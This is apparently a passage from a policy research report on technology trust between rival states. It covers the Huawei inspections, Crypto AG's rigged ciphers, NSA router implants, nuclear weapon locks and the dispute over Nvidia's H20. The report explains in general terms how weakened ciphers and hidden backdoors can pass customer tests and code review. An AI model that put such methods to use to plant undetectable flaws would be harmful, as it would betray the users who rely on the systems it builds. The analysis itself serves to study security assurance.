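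These figures do not show how Huawei compared with its main European competitors, Ericsson and Nokia, because Britain published no similar inspections of their code. Some of the defects would be bad by any standard, but a company that opens its code to a permanent team of inspectors will have more known flaws than one that does not.

### Why the centre could not match the code to the equipment

Compilers turn source code into a binary, the file that a machine runs, which is much harder for people to understand. Inspectors who read Huawei's source code would learn little about British networks if Huawei had built the installed binaries from different code. Tom's Hardware's *UK Report* pointed out that the company could have supplied a clean version for review and installed one with a backdoor.

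To rule this out, the inspectors wanted to establish binary equivalence. In principle, they could build the product themselves from the reviewed code and compare the result with Huawei's binary. The two did not have to be identical, but the inspectors had to be able to explain any difference.

HCSEC first tried this in 2011 and failed. Staff at Huawei's headquarters had been sending only the source code they thought was needed for the features British operators had bought. Huawei agreed in December 2016 to supply everything and did so in 2017, three months ahead of schedule. Every new package contained more code than the one it replaced. The inspectors had spent years reading incomplete programs, though the board did not accuse Huawei of hiding anything.

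The NCSC and HCSEC asked Huawei to analyse four products from different parts of its business. Even with the full code, nobody could reliably rebuild any of them at first. After a lot of work, the two sides managed this for one, a piece of broadband equipment, but no British operator could install that version because it depended on other software that their networks did not have.

The inspectors traced the trouble to the way Huawei built its software. Its engineers used virtual machines, which are simulated computers, without first clearing out files from earlier builds. Some of the compilers were long out of date and could produce different binaries from the same source code. Components with the same version number had different contents, and some components reverted to older versions when the product containing them was updated.

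With a build process like this, binaries can differ even when nobody has tampered with the code, so a mismatch is not evidence of a backdoor, but a malicious change could go unnoticed among the differences. HCSEC had described many of these problems in a 2016 report, which Huawei rejected at the time. By the end of 2018, HCSEC and the NCSC thought Huawei should redesign the whole build process before anyone spent much more effort comparing binaries.

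Progress was faster after that. HCSEC verified eight product builds in 2019. Huawei supplied eight that met the requirement in 2020 and promised binary equivalence from December 2020 for all official releases of network products sold in Britain. The NCSC had doubts about whether this would last, because in 2019 Huawei was still achieving it through a special project for Britain rather than as a normal part of making software. British operators were also running five versions of Huawei's 5G base station software, and HCSEC had to analyse each one.

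It took inspectors about eight years from the first attempt before they could be confident, for a handful of builds, that they had read the right program. The board added that this link "in no way confers an assurance on either engineering quality or security". A flaw in the source code will also be in the matching binary. Inspectors also have to repeat the check whenever the software changes, a difficulty that Kaspersky's transparency centres faced too.

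### Chinese interference or bad engineering?

The NCSC did not believe the defects resulted from Chinese state interference, and the board published this judgement in 2019 and 2020. The judgement is significant because the NCSC is part of an intelligence agency whose cleared engineers had studied the products for years. If they had found a deliberate backdoor, Britain would have had little reason to keep describing Huawei's problems as basic incompetence.

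In a statement by its rotating chairman, Guo Ping, Huawei (2019) said the board's report confirmed there were no backdoors in its equipment. The board had not written this. Its judgement covered only the defects the inspectors had identified, and at the time they could not be sure they had examined the same software that was running in British networks. A backdoor disguised as a careless mistake would also be hard to pick out among several hundred real mistakes.

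Huawei's *Media Statement Regarding the 2019 HCSEC Oversight Board Report* made the more reasonable argument that finding these problems showed the inspection system was working, and the NCSC agreed. Huawei had responded to the 2018 report by promising to keep improving its engineering, according to Jackson's *Gov Report Warns UK Telecoms May Face Security Risk from Huawei* (2018). The company had let British officials search its live development systems in Shanghai, which is more access than most companies would give. This openness helped produce what Skadden's *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019) called the most detailed public expression of concern about Huawei by any national government to date. The law firm thought these published concerns strengthened the American case.

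Poor engineering was a security risk whoever was responsible for it. An attacker who knew about the flaws and could reach the equipment might read customers' traffic, change how the network worked or shut parts of it down. Criminals or any government could do this, and China would not need Huawei's cooperation. Bad management of components also made flaws harder to fix, because repairing one copy of a library leaves the flaw in all the others.

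This danger had limits. Most British operators designed their networks so that outsiders could not easily send messages to the vulnerable equipment, and the NCSC knew of no case in Britain where anyone had exploited the flaws found in 2019. It also thought that HCSEC's work gave Britain a good understanding of the defects in equipment already installed, and it could tell Huawei how to fix them if necessary. It was much less confident about new products, which might have different, undiscovered faults.

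### Why Britain changed its mind in 2020

On 28 January 2020 the government announced that Huawei could have a limited role in new networks. Operators were to keep it out of the most sensitive parts, including the core, which controls the network and directs traffic. They were to limit its share of the remaining 5G and full-fibre equipment to 35%. They also had to follow a special risk management plan for Huawei, which included HCSEC's inspections.

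Less than six months later, on 14 July, the government told operators to stop buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of the year and to remove what they had from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. The decision followed a change in American policy on chips. The government did not announce that anyone had found a backdoor in those months.

The US Commerce Department put Huawei on its trade blacklist, the Entity List, in May 2019, which restricted the company's access to American goods. Huawei began replacing American parts in its products. HCSEC started to analyse the modified equipment late that year and found that it would need to do more work on hardware to reach the same level of confidence. In May 2020 the department also restricted foreign factories from making chips to Huawei's designs if they used certain American software or equipment, as most advanced factories did.

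The NCSC expected Huawei to need different chips from unfamiliar sources, and feared that neither it nor HCSEC could then provide sufficient assurance for some products. The argument is coherent, because Britain's limited confidence in Huawei depended on years of experience with particular equipment, and much of that experience would not apply to a redesigned product. The decision also let operators keep Huawei equipment in their older mobile networks, which suggests that ministers did not see every existing Huawei device as an urgent threat.

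In effect, the United States made Huawei's products harder for Britain to trust by changing what Huawei could put in them. The blacklist also covered HCSEC, because the centre was legally part of Huawei's British company. This delayed the delivery of some testing tools, and in November 2020 Huawei transferred the centre to a new company that was not on the list.

Politics probably mattered too. American officials had pressed Britain to ban Huawei, and in March 2020 a group of the government's own MPs had voted to exclude it from 5G. It is hard to tell from the outside whether the chip rules would have been enough without this pressure, or whether they mainly gave ministers a good technical reason for a decision that had become convenient. The Oversight Board did not take part in the decision. A 2021 law gave the government power to enforce such bans, and in October 2022 ministers issued binding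 instructions to operators, keeping the 2027 deadline.

### Rules in the European Union

The European Union left most decisions about Huawei to its member states. In January 2020 they agreed on the 5G toolbox, a set of recommended security measures that included keeping high-risk suppliers out of the most important parts of a network. The toolbox was not binding, so some countries restricted Huawei heavily and others hardly at all. The European Commission, the EU's executive, said in 2023 that Huawei and ZTE posed materially higher risks than other 5G suppliers.

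In January 2026 the Commission proposed a law to make such restrictions compulsory. Mobile operators would have three years from the publication of a list of high-risk suppliers to remove key components made by those suppliers. The European Parliament and the member states' governments had to approve the proposal. Germany had already reached an agreement with operators in 2024. They were to remove critical Huawei and ZTE components from their 5G cores by the end of 2026, and to replace both companies' critical management software in the rest of their 5G networks by the end of 2029.

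## Crypto AG and intercepted routers: cases in which the suspicion was right

The CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought the Swiss cipher-machine company Crypto AG in 1970 and sold governments machines whose messages they could read. In a separate operation, which became public in 2014, the NSA opened parcels of American network equipment on their way to foreign buyers and added hidden components or programs, called implants, that gave it access. The evidence against Crypto AG is much stronger than the evidence against Kaspersky or Huawei, since no public evidence proves that either company spied on customers for its government.

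A joint investigation by the Washington Post, the German broadcaster ZDF and Swiss television (SRF) revealed the full story of Crypto AG in February 2020. The journalists, whose findings DW summarised in *How did US and Germany spy on world leaders?* (2020), had obtained an internal CIA history and related German papers. The GPDel, the Swiss parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services, then got its own copy of the CIA history. It wrote in *Fall Crypto AG* (2020) that it had no doubt the document was authentic, though it found mistakes in the details about Switzerland. Swissinfo reported that Bernd Schmidbauer, a former minister in the German chancellery, also confirmed the operation.

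### How two intelligence services came to own the company

The fullest technical account is Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*, by Paul Reuvers and Marc Simons, who advised the journalists. Boris Hagelin, the company's Swedish founder, had sold the US Army the design for a portable cipher machine during the Second World War. From the early 1950s he had an unwritten understanding with American intelligence about who could buy his best machines, and in 1960 he signed a contract with the CIA, which paid him $600,000 for lost sales and $75,000 a year as a consultant. NATO members, Switzerland and Sweden could buy any machine, and the CIA decided what other countries could buy.

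In the late 1960s French and German intelligence proposed buying Crypto AG from the aging Hagelin. The Americans joined the Germans and shut out the French. In June 1970 the BND and the CIA bought the company for 25 million Swiss francs, about $7 million, each taking half the shares. They hid their ownership behind a holding company in Liechtenstein. The law firm that administered it did not know the BND was involved, and the German trustee did not know about the CIA.

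Very few people inside Crypto AG knew either. Greg Miller, the Post reporter who obtained the CIA history, said in NPR's *Uncovering The CIA's Audacious Operation That Gave Them Access To State Secrets* that usually only the chief executive and one or two board members did. Hundreds of engineers and salespeople thought they worked for an ordinary Swiss business.

### How a weakened cipher can pass a customer's tests

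Crypto AG's electronic machines used a secret key to generate a long stream of ones and zeros, which they combined with the message to scramble it. The receiving machine used the same key to generate the same stream and unscramble the message. The messages were safe only if nobody without the key could work out the stream.

A customer can easily check that messages come out correctly at the other end. It can also check that the stream contains about as many ones as zeros, has no obvious patterns and takes a long time to repeat, but a stream can pass all these tests and still be predictable.

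The basic component of these machines is the shift register, a row of cells that each hold one bit, a one or a zero. At each step the bits move along one place, and the bit at the end becomes the output. The machine then fills the empty cell with a one if the bits in certain chosen cells added up to an odd number, or a zero if the total was even. With well-chosen cells, a 16-cell register can produce 65,535 bits before it repeats, and they will look random in ordinary statistical tests. But the rule is so simple that anyone who learns 32 successive bits can calculate the rest. An eavesdropper could learn them by correctly guessing a few words of a message, such as a standard greeting.

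Real machines combined registers in more complicated ways, which should have made this kind of calculation hopeless. The NSA's Peter Jenks found designs whose output looked random but could be broken by someone who understood the design and had enough computing power. He first tried the idea on the CX-52, a mechanical machine whose key stream could repeat after a short time, which made it easy to break. The new version took much longer to repeat, and Crypto AG advertised it as more secure, but the NSA could predict its motion.

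The agencies still had to intercept the scrambled messages, usually from radio or other communications links, and break them. According to Crypto Museum, one voice encryptor hid its key at the start of each transmission, but the other machines were weaker than they appeared.

### What the agencies read

Crypto AG sold machines to more than 120 countries, according to Miller. In 1977 the NSA could read about 57% of the enciphered messages it intercepted. Crypto Museum reports an estimate that the figure would have been 29% or less without the operation. By about 1980 the NSA could read 96% of the intercepted traffic from the electronic machines that the Americans and Germans had influenced.

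The machines let the Americans read the messages Egypt's delegation sent home from the 1978 Camp David peace talks with Israel, so President Carter's negotiators knew what Egypt was willing to concede. The Americans also followed Iran's internal discussions after militants seized the US embassy in Tehran in 1979, although this did not help Carter free the hostages before he left office. In 1988 the operation yielded 19,000 Iranian messages, 80–90% of the country's total traffic.

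South America's military dictatorships used the machines too, including for Operation Condor, their joint campaign to hunt down dissidents across borders. The National Security Archive's *Operation Condor Countries Used Crypto AG Devices* (2020) raises the question of how much American officials knew about the atrocities. Miller saw little sign that the United States had made a real effort to stop them.

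The owners could not keep the weaknesses to themselves. Denmark, Sweden, France and the Netherlands learned to break the machines' encryption in a secret alliance with Germany. Miller credits the United States with helping Britain read Argentine messages during the 1982 Falklands War, but Crypto Museum says the NSA refused and the Dutch Navy helped instead. From 1993, Switzerland's foreign intelligence service gathered details of the weak ciphers so that it could read other countries' messages.

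### Customers and police who suspected something

Several customers found real flaws in Crypto AG's machines, then trusted the company to repair them. In June 1979 the Argentine Navy discovered a weakness in the HC-500 series, then Crypto AG's main product, and summoned the chief executive to Buenos Aires. A Crypto AG engineer who did not know who owned the company had found the same weakness that February. About 100 characters of known text were enough to break a message. The NSA had already designed a replacement cipher that would withstand this attack but that the agency could still break, and Argentina accepted it. Italy and Egypt had similar experiences with an earlier machine.

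Peter Frutiger, Crypto AG's head of research and development, gave Syria a secure cipher for its voice encryptors. According to Crypto Museum, the company fired him in 1977, but Frutiger said in 2020 that he had known about the operation, worked with the agencies and left for reasons of conscience.

In 1977 Crypto AG's former head of development told the Swiss federal police that German and American intelligence owned the company and had it weaken machines for export. The police asked the army's signals office to investigate. A suitable machine did not arrive from a neighbouring country until 1982. A year later the office concluded that it could neither prove nor rule out tampering, though it did find that the machine's circuits differed from the description in the user manual. Most customers had less evidence than the Swiss experts, who had a machine to examine and an insider's account of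 what to look for.

In March 1992 Iran arrested Hans Bühler, one of Crypto AG's best salesmen, and held him for nine months. He did not know who owned the company. Miller says the interrogators asked him what was wrong with the machines. Crypto Museum says the official accusations, which included spying and bribery, never mentioned rigged equipment. It also says the CIA later thought Iran had wanted to exchange him for an Iranian held in Switzerland. Both accounts may be true, since interrogators can ask about things that are not in the charges. The BND secretly put up $1 million for his bail. Crypto AG fired him soon after his return, and he took his suspicions to the press.

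The Swiss police reopened the matter in 1994. They questioned Bühler and 20 other current and former staff, directors and advisers, but only two people could describe any alleged manipulation. The police could trace the company's ownership only as far as a Liechtenstein foundation with German capital. Swiss foreign intelligence had known since the previous autumn that the Americans and Germans owned Crypto AG, but it told the police that it had no evidence of foreign intelligence services behind the company. In 1997, at Crypto AG's request, the police sent it a letter summarising their inconclusive findings.

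The Bühler affair helped persuade the Germans to leave, and the CIA became the sole owner in June 1994. When the Baltimore Sun described the NSA's involvement in 1995, Crypto AG's chief executive dismissed the allegations as "pure invention". The company kept selling for more than 20 years after that, though it struggled as customers moved to encryption software and to published ciphers, which any mathematician could examine. The CIA's involvement ended in 2018, when new owners bought parts of the business.

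### What the Soviet Union and China gained by not buying

The Soviet Union and China never bought Crypto AG's machines. Miller says the Soviet government would not have trusted its secrets to Western equipment and could build sophisticated machines of its own. Both countries therefore escaped this operation, a large benefit given how much of other countries' traffic the NSA read.

Their suspicion was useful because they could act on it. Many smaller states could not design a good cipher machine, and the alternatives to Crypto AG on the market were often no better. After the Falklands War, Egypt turned to an Austrian supplier, Mils Electronic, which Western intelligence also controlled, though it is unclear how many of its machines the agencies could read. Gretag, an independent Swiss competitor, sold machines that the NSA found very hard to break. American intelligence helped spread false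 stories that Gretag's products were insecure. A government that believed them might have switched from Gretag to Crypto AG.

Making its own machines did not protect a country from mistakes in its ciphers or from human spies. It also could not protect what Soviet or Chinese diplomats told diplomats from a country that used Crypto AG machines, if those diplomats then reported the conversation home.

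A rule against buying from rival states would not have exposed the problem either, since Crypto AG appeared to come from a neutral one. Even buying from a domestic company did not guarantee secure equipment. The GPDel accepted that Crypto AG had never sold weak machines to the Swiss government, which could inspect them and influence their design. But another Swiss company, Omnisec, sold weakened devices to federal agencies, including the intelligence services, according to *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020). The defence ministry learned of the problem between 2002 and 2008 and took steps to fix it.

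### American routers opened on the way to the customer

The NSA tampered with equipment made by companies it did not own. In May 2014 the journalist Glenn Greenwald published *No Place to Hide*, a book based on documents from Edward Snowden. It included a June 2010 article from an internal NSA newsletter that described how the agency intercepted deliveries of servers, routers and other network equipment to its targets. Staff took the parcels to a secret location, installed implants, repacked the equipment and sent it on. A photograph showed them opening a box with the logo of Cisco, an American company and one of the world's largest makers of routers.

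The article called these operations some of the NSA hacking unit's most productive. In one case, an implant connected to the agency several months after delivery. A fuller version that Der Spiegel published in 2015 identified the customer as Syria's state telecoms company. The NSA had expected access to part of the country's internet backbone and found that the mobile phone network used the same equipment.

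Cisco's general counsel, Mark Chandler, responded within days that the company should be able to count on the government not to interfere with lawful deliveries. Cisco also said that it did not work with any government to weaken its products. Its chief executive, John Chambers, wrote to President Obama asking for new rules on government surveillance and warning that such operations would undermine trust in American technology. By March 2015 Cisco was sending some sensitive orders to addresses with no connection to the customer, so that an interceptor would not know whose equipment it was. This does not help if the NSA can identify the buyer another way.

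Nothing in the published documents indicates that Cisco knew. The method suggests that it did not, because an agency with the maker's cooperation would have less reason to divert and repack parcels. Cisco could still have helped in other ways, but its denial is quite believable.

Crypto AG's leadership was complicit, whereas Cisco was apparently unwitting. Even if everyone at Cisco had told the truth, a customer who received a tampered router was exposed. Bühler could likewise have honestly assured Iran that Crypto AG's machines were secure, and been wrong. A sincere denial, such as Nvidia's about its chips, is evidence of what the company knows and intends, but it cannot rule out that an intelligence service has broken into the company, as the NSA did with Huawei, or tampered with the product after it left the factory.

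Interception in transit and a complicit maker require different precautions. Reviewing Cisco's source code would not reveal a component that someone added in transit, but a customer could collect the equipment in person and compare its software with a copy obtained separately from Cisco. An honest maker has good reason to help with this. If the maker is complicit, however, it controls the reference copy and the repairs, so the customer needs its own experts who can test the design, or a published design that many outsiders have studied.

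### How common such operations might be

The Crypto AG case shows that intelligence services can run a supplier for decades without it losing most of its customers, even when clues are public. While researching a book published in 1982, the author James Bamford found papers of William Friedman, the NSA cryptologist who had negotiated with Hagelin. The US government reclassified them, according to the National Security Archive. More allegations followed in the 1990s, so the absence of a public scandal is weak evidence that a supplier is uncompromised.

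The practice seems to have been widespread in the market for cipher machines. According to a fact sheet that the GPDel received in 2007, many manufacturers deliberately built in weaknesses for certain customers, and American and some allied intelligence services were behind this. Crypto Museum, relying on unreleased CIA and BND documents, lists 14 other companies as under Western intelligence control, in addition to three that the agencies owned. It does not say how far this control went in each case, and not every product was necessarily weak.

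That proportion is not a reliable guide to antivirus software, phone networks or chips. Cipher machines were an unusually attractive target because most buyers were governments, which used them for their most secret messages. A few suppliers dominated the market, and they kept their ciphers secret. Exposed operations are also a poor sample, because the most successful ones may still be secret and suppliers that refused to cooperate rarely make the news.

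The United States ran both operations, one of them with German help, and both became public through leaks. They make it reasonable for Chinese or Russian officials to worry about American products, for much the same reasons that American officials give for avoiding Chinese and Russian ones. They do not prove that Russia used Kaspersky or that China used Huawei in the same way.

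## Nuclear weapon locks: how some states shared a safeguard and others refused it

A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock that prevents unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. During the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about PALs, and writers on AI often cite this as a case of a state helping a rival to protect something dangerous. The United States refused China's request for help. After 2001 it gave Pakistan other security equipment but apparently no locks, and Pakistan suspected that an American lock might let the Americans disable its weapons.

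### How the locks work

The United States wanted PALs largely because it kept nuclear weapons in allied countries. Officials worried that an ally might seize one or that an unstable person might try to fire one, according to the National Security Archive. President Kennedy stopped sending more weapons to NATO allies in Europe until plans for the locks were under way. In June 1962, his *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* committed the government to buying PALs for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, whether American or allied forces would use the weapons.

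The earliest versions were mechanical combination locks. Some blocked the cavity through which the nuclear material had to pass, some broke an electrical circuit, and others kept people away from the control panel. Later locks used electrical switches and opened when someone entered a four-digit code from a portable device. Newer versions had longer codes and shut after a few wrong guesses. Some later American PALs also accept a code that disables the weapon entirely.

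An early PAL can be explained without giving much away, since it is basically a coded switch somewhere in the path to detonation. The details of modern PALs are much more sensitive. Their parts sit deep inside the weapon, and some encrypt information the weapon needs to detonate properly, so a thief cannot simply cut the lock out and join the wires. Explaining why this works might require explaining how the weapon fires, and could help someone get past the locks on American weapons.

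### What the Americans told the Soviet Union

Accounts agree that the United States shared something about its nuclear weapon locks with the Soviet Union, but they disagree about when and how much. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) says that the United States shared "basic designs" in the early 1960s. In a 2024 comparison of several such cases, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding gives the same date but says that the Americans passed on only the general concept. They did some of this publicly in December 1962, when John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, discussed the locks in a speech at an arms control conference in Michigan. Other accounts say that the United States offered its technology in 1971 and that the Soviet Union then developed a similar system.

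The accounts may disagree less than they seem to about what the Americans shared, because a "basic design" for a coded switch is not much more than the concept. None of them describes Americans handing over a working lock.

The 1971 date may come from an agreement the two countries signed on 30 September that year to reduce the risk of accidental nuclear war. It grew out of discussions alongside the main arms control talks, according to the U.S. Department of State. Each side promised to maintain and improve its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use, but according to a summary by PNND, a disarmament network of parliamentarians, each would take the measures it considered necessary. The promise did not require either country to show the other its locks. The Americans may still have told the Soviets more around that time, in which case both dates could be right.

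The lesson of this case depends on whether the Americans shared the idea in the early 1960s or in 1971. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) argues that a history of contact between experts helped make the Soviet cooperation possible, so the United States should start talking to Chinese AI specialists now. This argument fits 1971 fairly well, because the two governments had by then been negotiating over nuclear arms for two years. It fits the early 1960s less well. Thousands of scientists, including Soviet ones, had met at conferences on civilian nuclear energy in 1955 and 1958, but the governments had little experience of cooperating on weapons, and in October 1962 they came close to war over Cuba. If the Americans shared the idea in those years, they did so without much trust, probably because they lost little by sharing a general idea.

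The Soviet Union eventually had electronic locks of its own. When it broke up in 1991, Ukraine had a large nuclear arsenal on its territory but could not operate it, because Russia controlled the locks and the command system. It is unclear how much the American hint contributed, because Soviet leaders had their own reasons to keep their generals from firing nuclear weapons without orders, and their engineers were able to design a coded switch.

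### China's request

China asked the United States for help with permissive action links (PALs) as early as 1982, according to *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026). Siegfried Hecker directed Los Alamos, one of the American nuclear weapons laboratories, from 1986 to 1997. One of his predecessors, Harold Agnew, visited China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur in 1982 as a private citizen. Agnew's hosts let him walk through the tunnels and take rock samples, and asked him many questions about American weapons, most of which he did not answer. They also gave him the request for help to take back to Washington. In the usual account, China asked in the early 1990s and the Clinton administration refused, fearing that the answer would reveal too much about American weapon design.

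The Department of Energy, which runs the weapons laboratories, refused on the grounds that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty prohibited it. Agnew thought this very short-sighted. The department's reading of the treaty was also doubtful. The treaty bans giving anyone nuclear weapons or control over them, and bans helping states without nuclear weapons to acquire them. But a lock is not a weapon, and the treaty counts China as a nuclear-weapon state because it tested a bomb before 1967. American secrecy law was a stronger obstacle because it restricts what officials can tell any foreign country about weapon design.

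China may well have asked more than once. In 1994 Hecker and his colleagues reported to the Energy Department that Chinese scientists had made some approaches about weapon safety and security. The Americans had concluded that China relied more on careful handling than on safety features built into the weapons. Its warheads apparently lacked a design feature that prevents a nuclear explosion if the conventional explosive inside goes off by accident. The Americans also guessed that Russia might already have helped China with PALs. If so, the American refusal had protected some secrets but had not kept the locks from China.

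Hecker proposed exchanges between the two countries' laboratories that would include weapon safety. The State Department limited them to less sensitive subjects, such as accounting for nuclear material. Many in Washington worried about Chinese espionage and possible Chinese links to the missile and nuclear programmes of Pakistan and North Korea. The laboratories hoped to build enough trust to discuss weapon safety later, but those discussions never took place. In 1999 a congressional committee led by Christopher Cox reported that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American warheads, and the exchanges collapsed.

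Hecker had proposed the programme, so he is hardly a neutral witness to its end. But his memoir complicates RAND's claim that a lack of earlier engagement impeded cooperation with China. By 1994 American and Chinese weapons scientists had been visiting each other for more than a decade, and the Chinese had shown the Americans some of their most secret sites. The scientists seem to have got on well, but officials in Washington had to approve any sharing, and many of them did not trust China.

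Official contact on nuclear security has since faded again. China and the United States jointly opened a training centre outside Beijing in 2016, but strategic competition has derailed engagement between the two governments, according to NTI (2026), an American non-profit that works to reduce nuclear dangers. Experts from the two countries met there in July 2026 without formal government talks.

### Pakistan after 2001

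Pakistan was an American partner in the war in Afghanistan, but neither country trusted the other much. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States worried that terrorists might get a Pakistani nuclear weapon or the material to make one. It set up a secret programme to help Pakistan protect both, which the New York Times revealed in November 2007. The programme spent about $100 million on training and equipment, roughly 1% of American aid to Pakistan over the period, according to *Managing the Danger from Pakistan's Nuclear Stockpile*. The Stimson Center, an American research institute, describes it as an attempt to repeat the success of American programmes that had secured weapons and material in the former Soviet Union.

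The equipment reportedly included helicopters, night-vision goggles, radiation detectors, fences, intrusion alarms and identity-card systems, according to a list from the Center for American Progress. Rumours spread in 2003 that the United States had also supplied PALs, but Pakistan denied this. Nearly everything on the list could work without anyone opening a weapon, and some items, such as fences, could not contain a kill switch. An American alarm or identity-card system could in principle leak information about a site, but it would not give anyone control over the weapons there.

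Pakistani officials feared that an American lock would contain a hidden means of disabling their weapons. They had some good reasons to worry, though no public evidence shows that the United States planned this. It had developed PALs partly to keep control of weapons stationed on its allies' soil, and some of its locks had a disabling code as an ordinary feature. Ukraine's experience had recently shown that weapons are of little use to a country when another country controls the locks. Pakistan would also have wanted its weapons to work in a war with India even if the United States was trying to stop the war.

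Pakistan could hardly have ruled out a kill switch by inspecting the locks. Britain spent years checking Huawei's equipment with the company's help, and could take apart as many samples as it liked. But American engineers design PALs to resist tampering and reveal as little as possible about how they work. An inspection close enough to rule out a kill switch would have shown Pakistan's engineers much of what the Americans wanted to hide. They would then have had to check every other lock and replacement part the same way.

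American objections alone might have prevented a transfer. The Non-Proliferation Treaty was a stronger argument against helping Pakistan than against helping China, because Pakistan first tested a weapon in 1998, too late for the treaty to count it as a nuclear-weapon state. According to RAND, officials also feared that with better locks Pakistan would feel safe keeping its weapons closer to readiness, which would increase the overall risk. A state has less need of locks if it stores its warheads apart from its missiles.

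Many American specialists still favoured sharing, since they thought Pakistan's weapons were the most likely to fall into terrorists' hands. Agnew argued that preventing unauthorised use mattered most, whichever country owned the weapon. In the end Pakistan is believed to have developed its own version of a PAL, with its own codes, and Pentagon officials said they considered its arsenal well secured. Pakistan knows who designed its locks, but outsiders cannot check how good they are.

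### Sharing an idea, a design or a device

Much of the argument about PALs depends on what exactly one country would give the other:

- An idea is a general description, such as "put a coded switch in the firing circuit and limit the number of guesses". The giver reveals little, and the receiver does not have to trust the giver because it builds everything itself. It does need engineers who can do the work, and they may make mistakes that the giver learned to avoid years ago.
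- A design includes drawings, components and the reasons for choosing them. It saves the receiver a lot of time but tells it how the giver's own locks work. The receiver can study the design before using it, although a clever weakness might survive the study. Argentina's navy accepted a new cipher from Crypto AG that the NSA had designed to be breakable.
- A device is the finished lock. It needs the least skill from the receiver, which has to trust the maker and everyone who handles the lock on the way, and may depend on the maker for repairs. The giver also risks letting the receiver take the lock apart.

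The Soviet Union got an idea, or at most a very simple design, while Pakistan was worried about a device. France received something in between in the early 1970s, when its scientists described their work on PALs to American scientists, who told them when they were on the wrong track. The Americans could correct mistakes without handing over their own designs, and the French kept control of what they built. But the French had to reveal a good deal about their own work, which would be much harder to ask of a rival than of an ally.

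### How far the comparison with AI goes

Bucknall and colleagues use the Soviet case to argue that a country that leads in a technology may share part of it when this serves its own interests. They suggest that it might also share a method that stops AI systems from copying or improving themselves without human approval, if this did not expose sensitive information. They also warn that joint work could let one side put a backdoor in shared infrastructure, which is close to what Pakistan feared. RAND is more cautious about technical help because many methods for making AI safer also make it more capable. It prefers exchanges on topics such as accident reporting.

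These proposals cover AI safety in general. For protecting model weights, the PAL is a weaker precedent. A nuclear weapon is a physical object with a limited number of paths to detonation, so a well-placed lock can do much to protect it. A developer has to load model weights onto many chips to serve customers, and a thief needs only one readable copy. Encryption protects the copies in storage, but the computers running the model usually have to decrypt them. The developer therefore has to secure the chips, the software that manages them, the network, the building and the employees with access. A rival's engineers already know to encrypt files and limit who can read them. They would gain much more from learning how to do this across a large data centre without slowing it down, but a developer would least want an adversary to have those details.

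Ding's comparison of nuclear cases supports the same conclusion. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), which reviews such comparisons, he found that states can share a simple safety technology fairly easily, but that sharing a complex one requires close technical cooperation and a lot of trust. On this view, the Soviet case is weak evidence about whether the United States and China could cooperate on something as complicated as securing model weights. The American refusals to share lock technology with China and Pakistan may be a better guide.

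Even a good lock depends on the people who use it. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that the US Air Force set the codes for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros and kept them that way until 1977, because commanders feared that the real codes might not arrive in time. The Air Force later told Congress that nobody had ever used such a code to enable a missile, which does not directly contradict Blair's claim about how the codes were set. An AI company's staff could similarly defeat an expensive security system if it got in the way of their work.

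The less famous cooperation on guarding nuclear material is probably a closer match. In June 1998, American and Chinese specialists demonstrated over a week at a civilian institute in Beijing how to combine equipment for protecting, tracking and measuring the material into a single system. Like the fences and training that Pakistan accepted, the work dealt with a whole site and its staff, and the Americans could take part without discussing the inside of a warhead. But the exchanges had much weaker political protection, and they ended within a year because of the Cox report.

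## Nvidia's H20: when proposed anti-smuggling checks looked like a backdoor

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), summoned Nvidia to explain what it called backdoor risks in the H20 chip. The CAC gave no technical evidence of a backdoor, and none seems to have become public since. It mainly cited calls by American politicians for exported chips to report their location. The politicians wanted to catch smugglers, and a location check alone cannot copy a chip's data or shut it down. But the checks would have run on other people's machines for the US government, and one of the politicians also wanted to stop unlicensed chips from working at all.

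### From a smuggling bill to a summons

The United States has restricted exports of its best AI chips to China since 2022, but smugglers have taken many there. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, they often use a shell company that legally imports chips into a third country such as Malaysia, relabels them, ships them to China and then disappears. The article cites a Financial Times investigation that found $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had secretly reached China in three months. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion.

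Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act on 9 May 2025, and House members from both parties introduced a companion bill on 15 May, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025). The bills would require chipmakers to equip advanced chips with a way to verify their location before exporting them.

Nvidia had designed the H20 to be weak enough for legal export to China. The US government stopped the sales anyway in April 2025 by requiring a licence, then told Nvidia in July that it would grant licences. American officials defended the decision in terms that did not help the chip's reputation in China. The treasury and commerce secretaries called the H20 a "fourth-generation" chip and said that selling it could curb Huawei's growth in the Chinese market, according to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025).

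On 21 July China's Ministry of State Security, its main civilian intelligence agency, warned that some foreign chips, devices and software might contain deliberate backdoors. It said a manufacturer could use special signals to switch on a camera or make a device send back data, and suggested that people in sensitive posts use Chinese chips and operating systems. Two days later, in its AI Action Plan, the White House told officials to explore "new and existing location verification features" on advanced chips. The CAC summoned Nvidia the following week.

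### What the regulator alleged

The CAC's notice, which Geopolitechs translated, makes three claims:

- Nvidia's computing chips had recently turned out to have serious security problems.
- US lawmakers had called for "tracking and location" features in advanced chips for export.
- American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technologies for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely were already mature.

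It required Nvidia to explain the risks from vulnerabilities and backdoors in the H20s it sold in China, and to submit supporting material.

The notice did not describe the security problems or identify who had found them. The claim about US lawmakers was true, but their bill had not passed, and it concerned future requirements for chipmakers. The notice did not name the experts either. Supporters of the bill had been arguing that Nvidia's chips could support location checks, because they wanted to persuade Congress that the plan was practical. Their arguments were evidence of what Nvidia could build, but gave little evidence of what was inside an H20.

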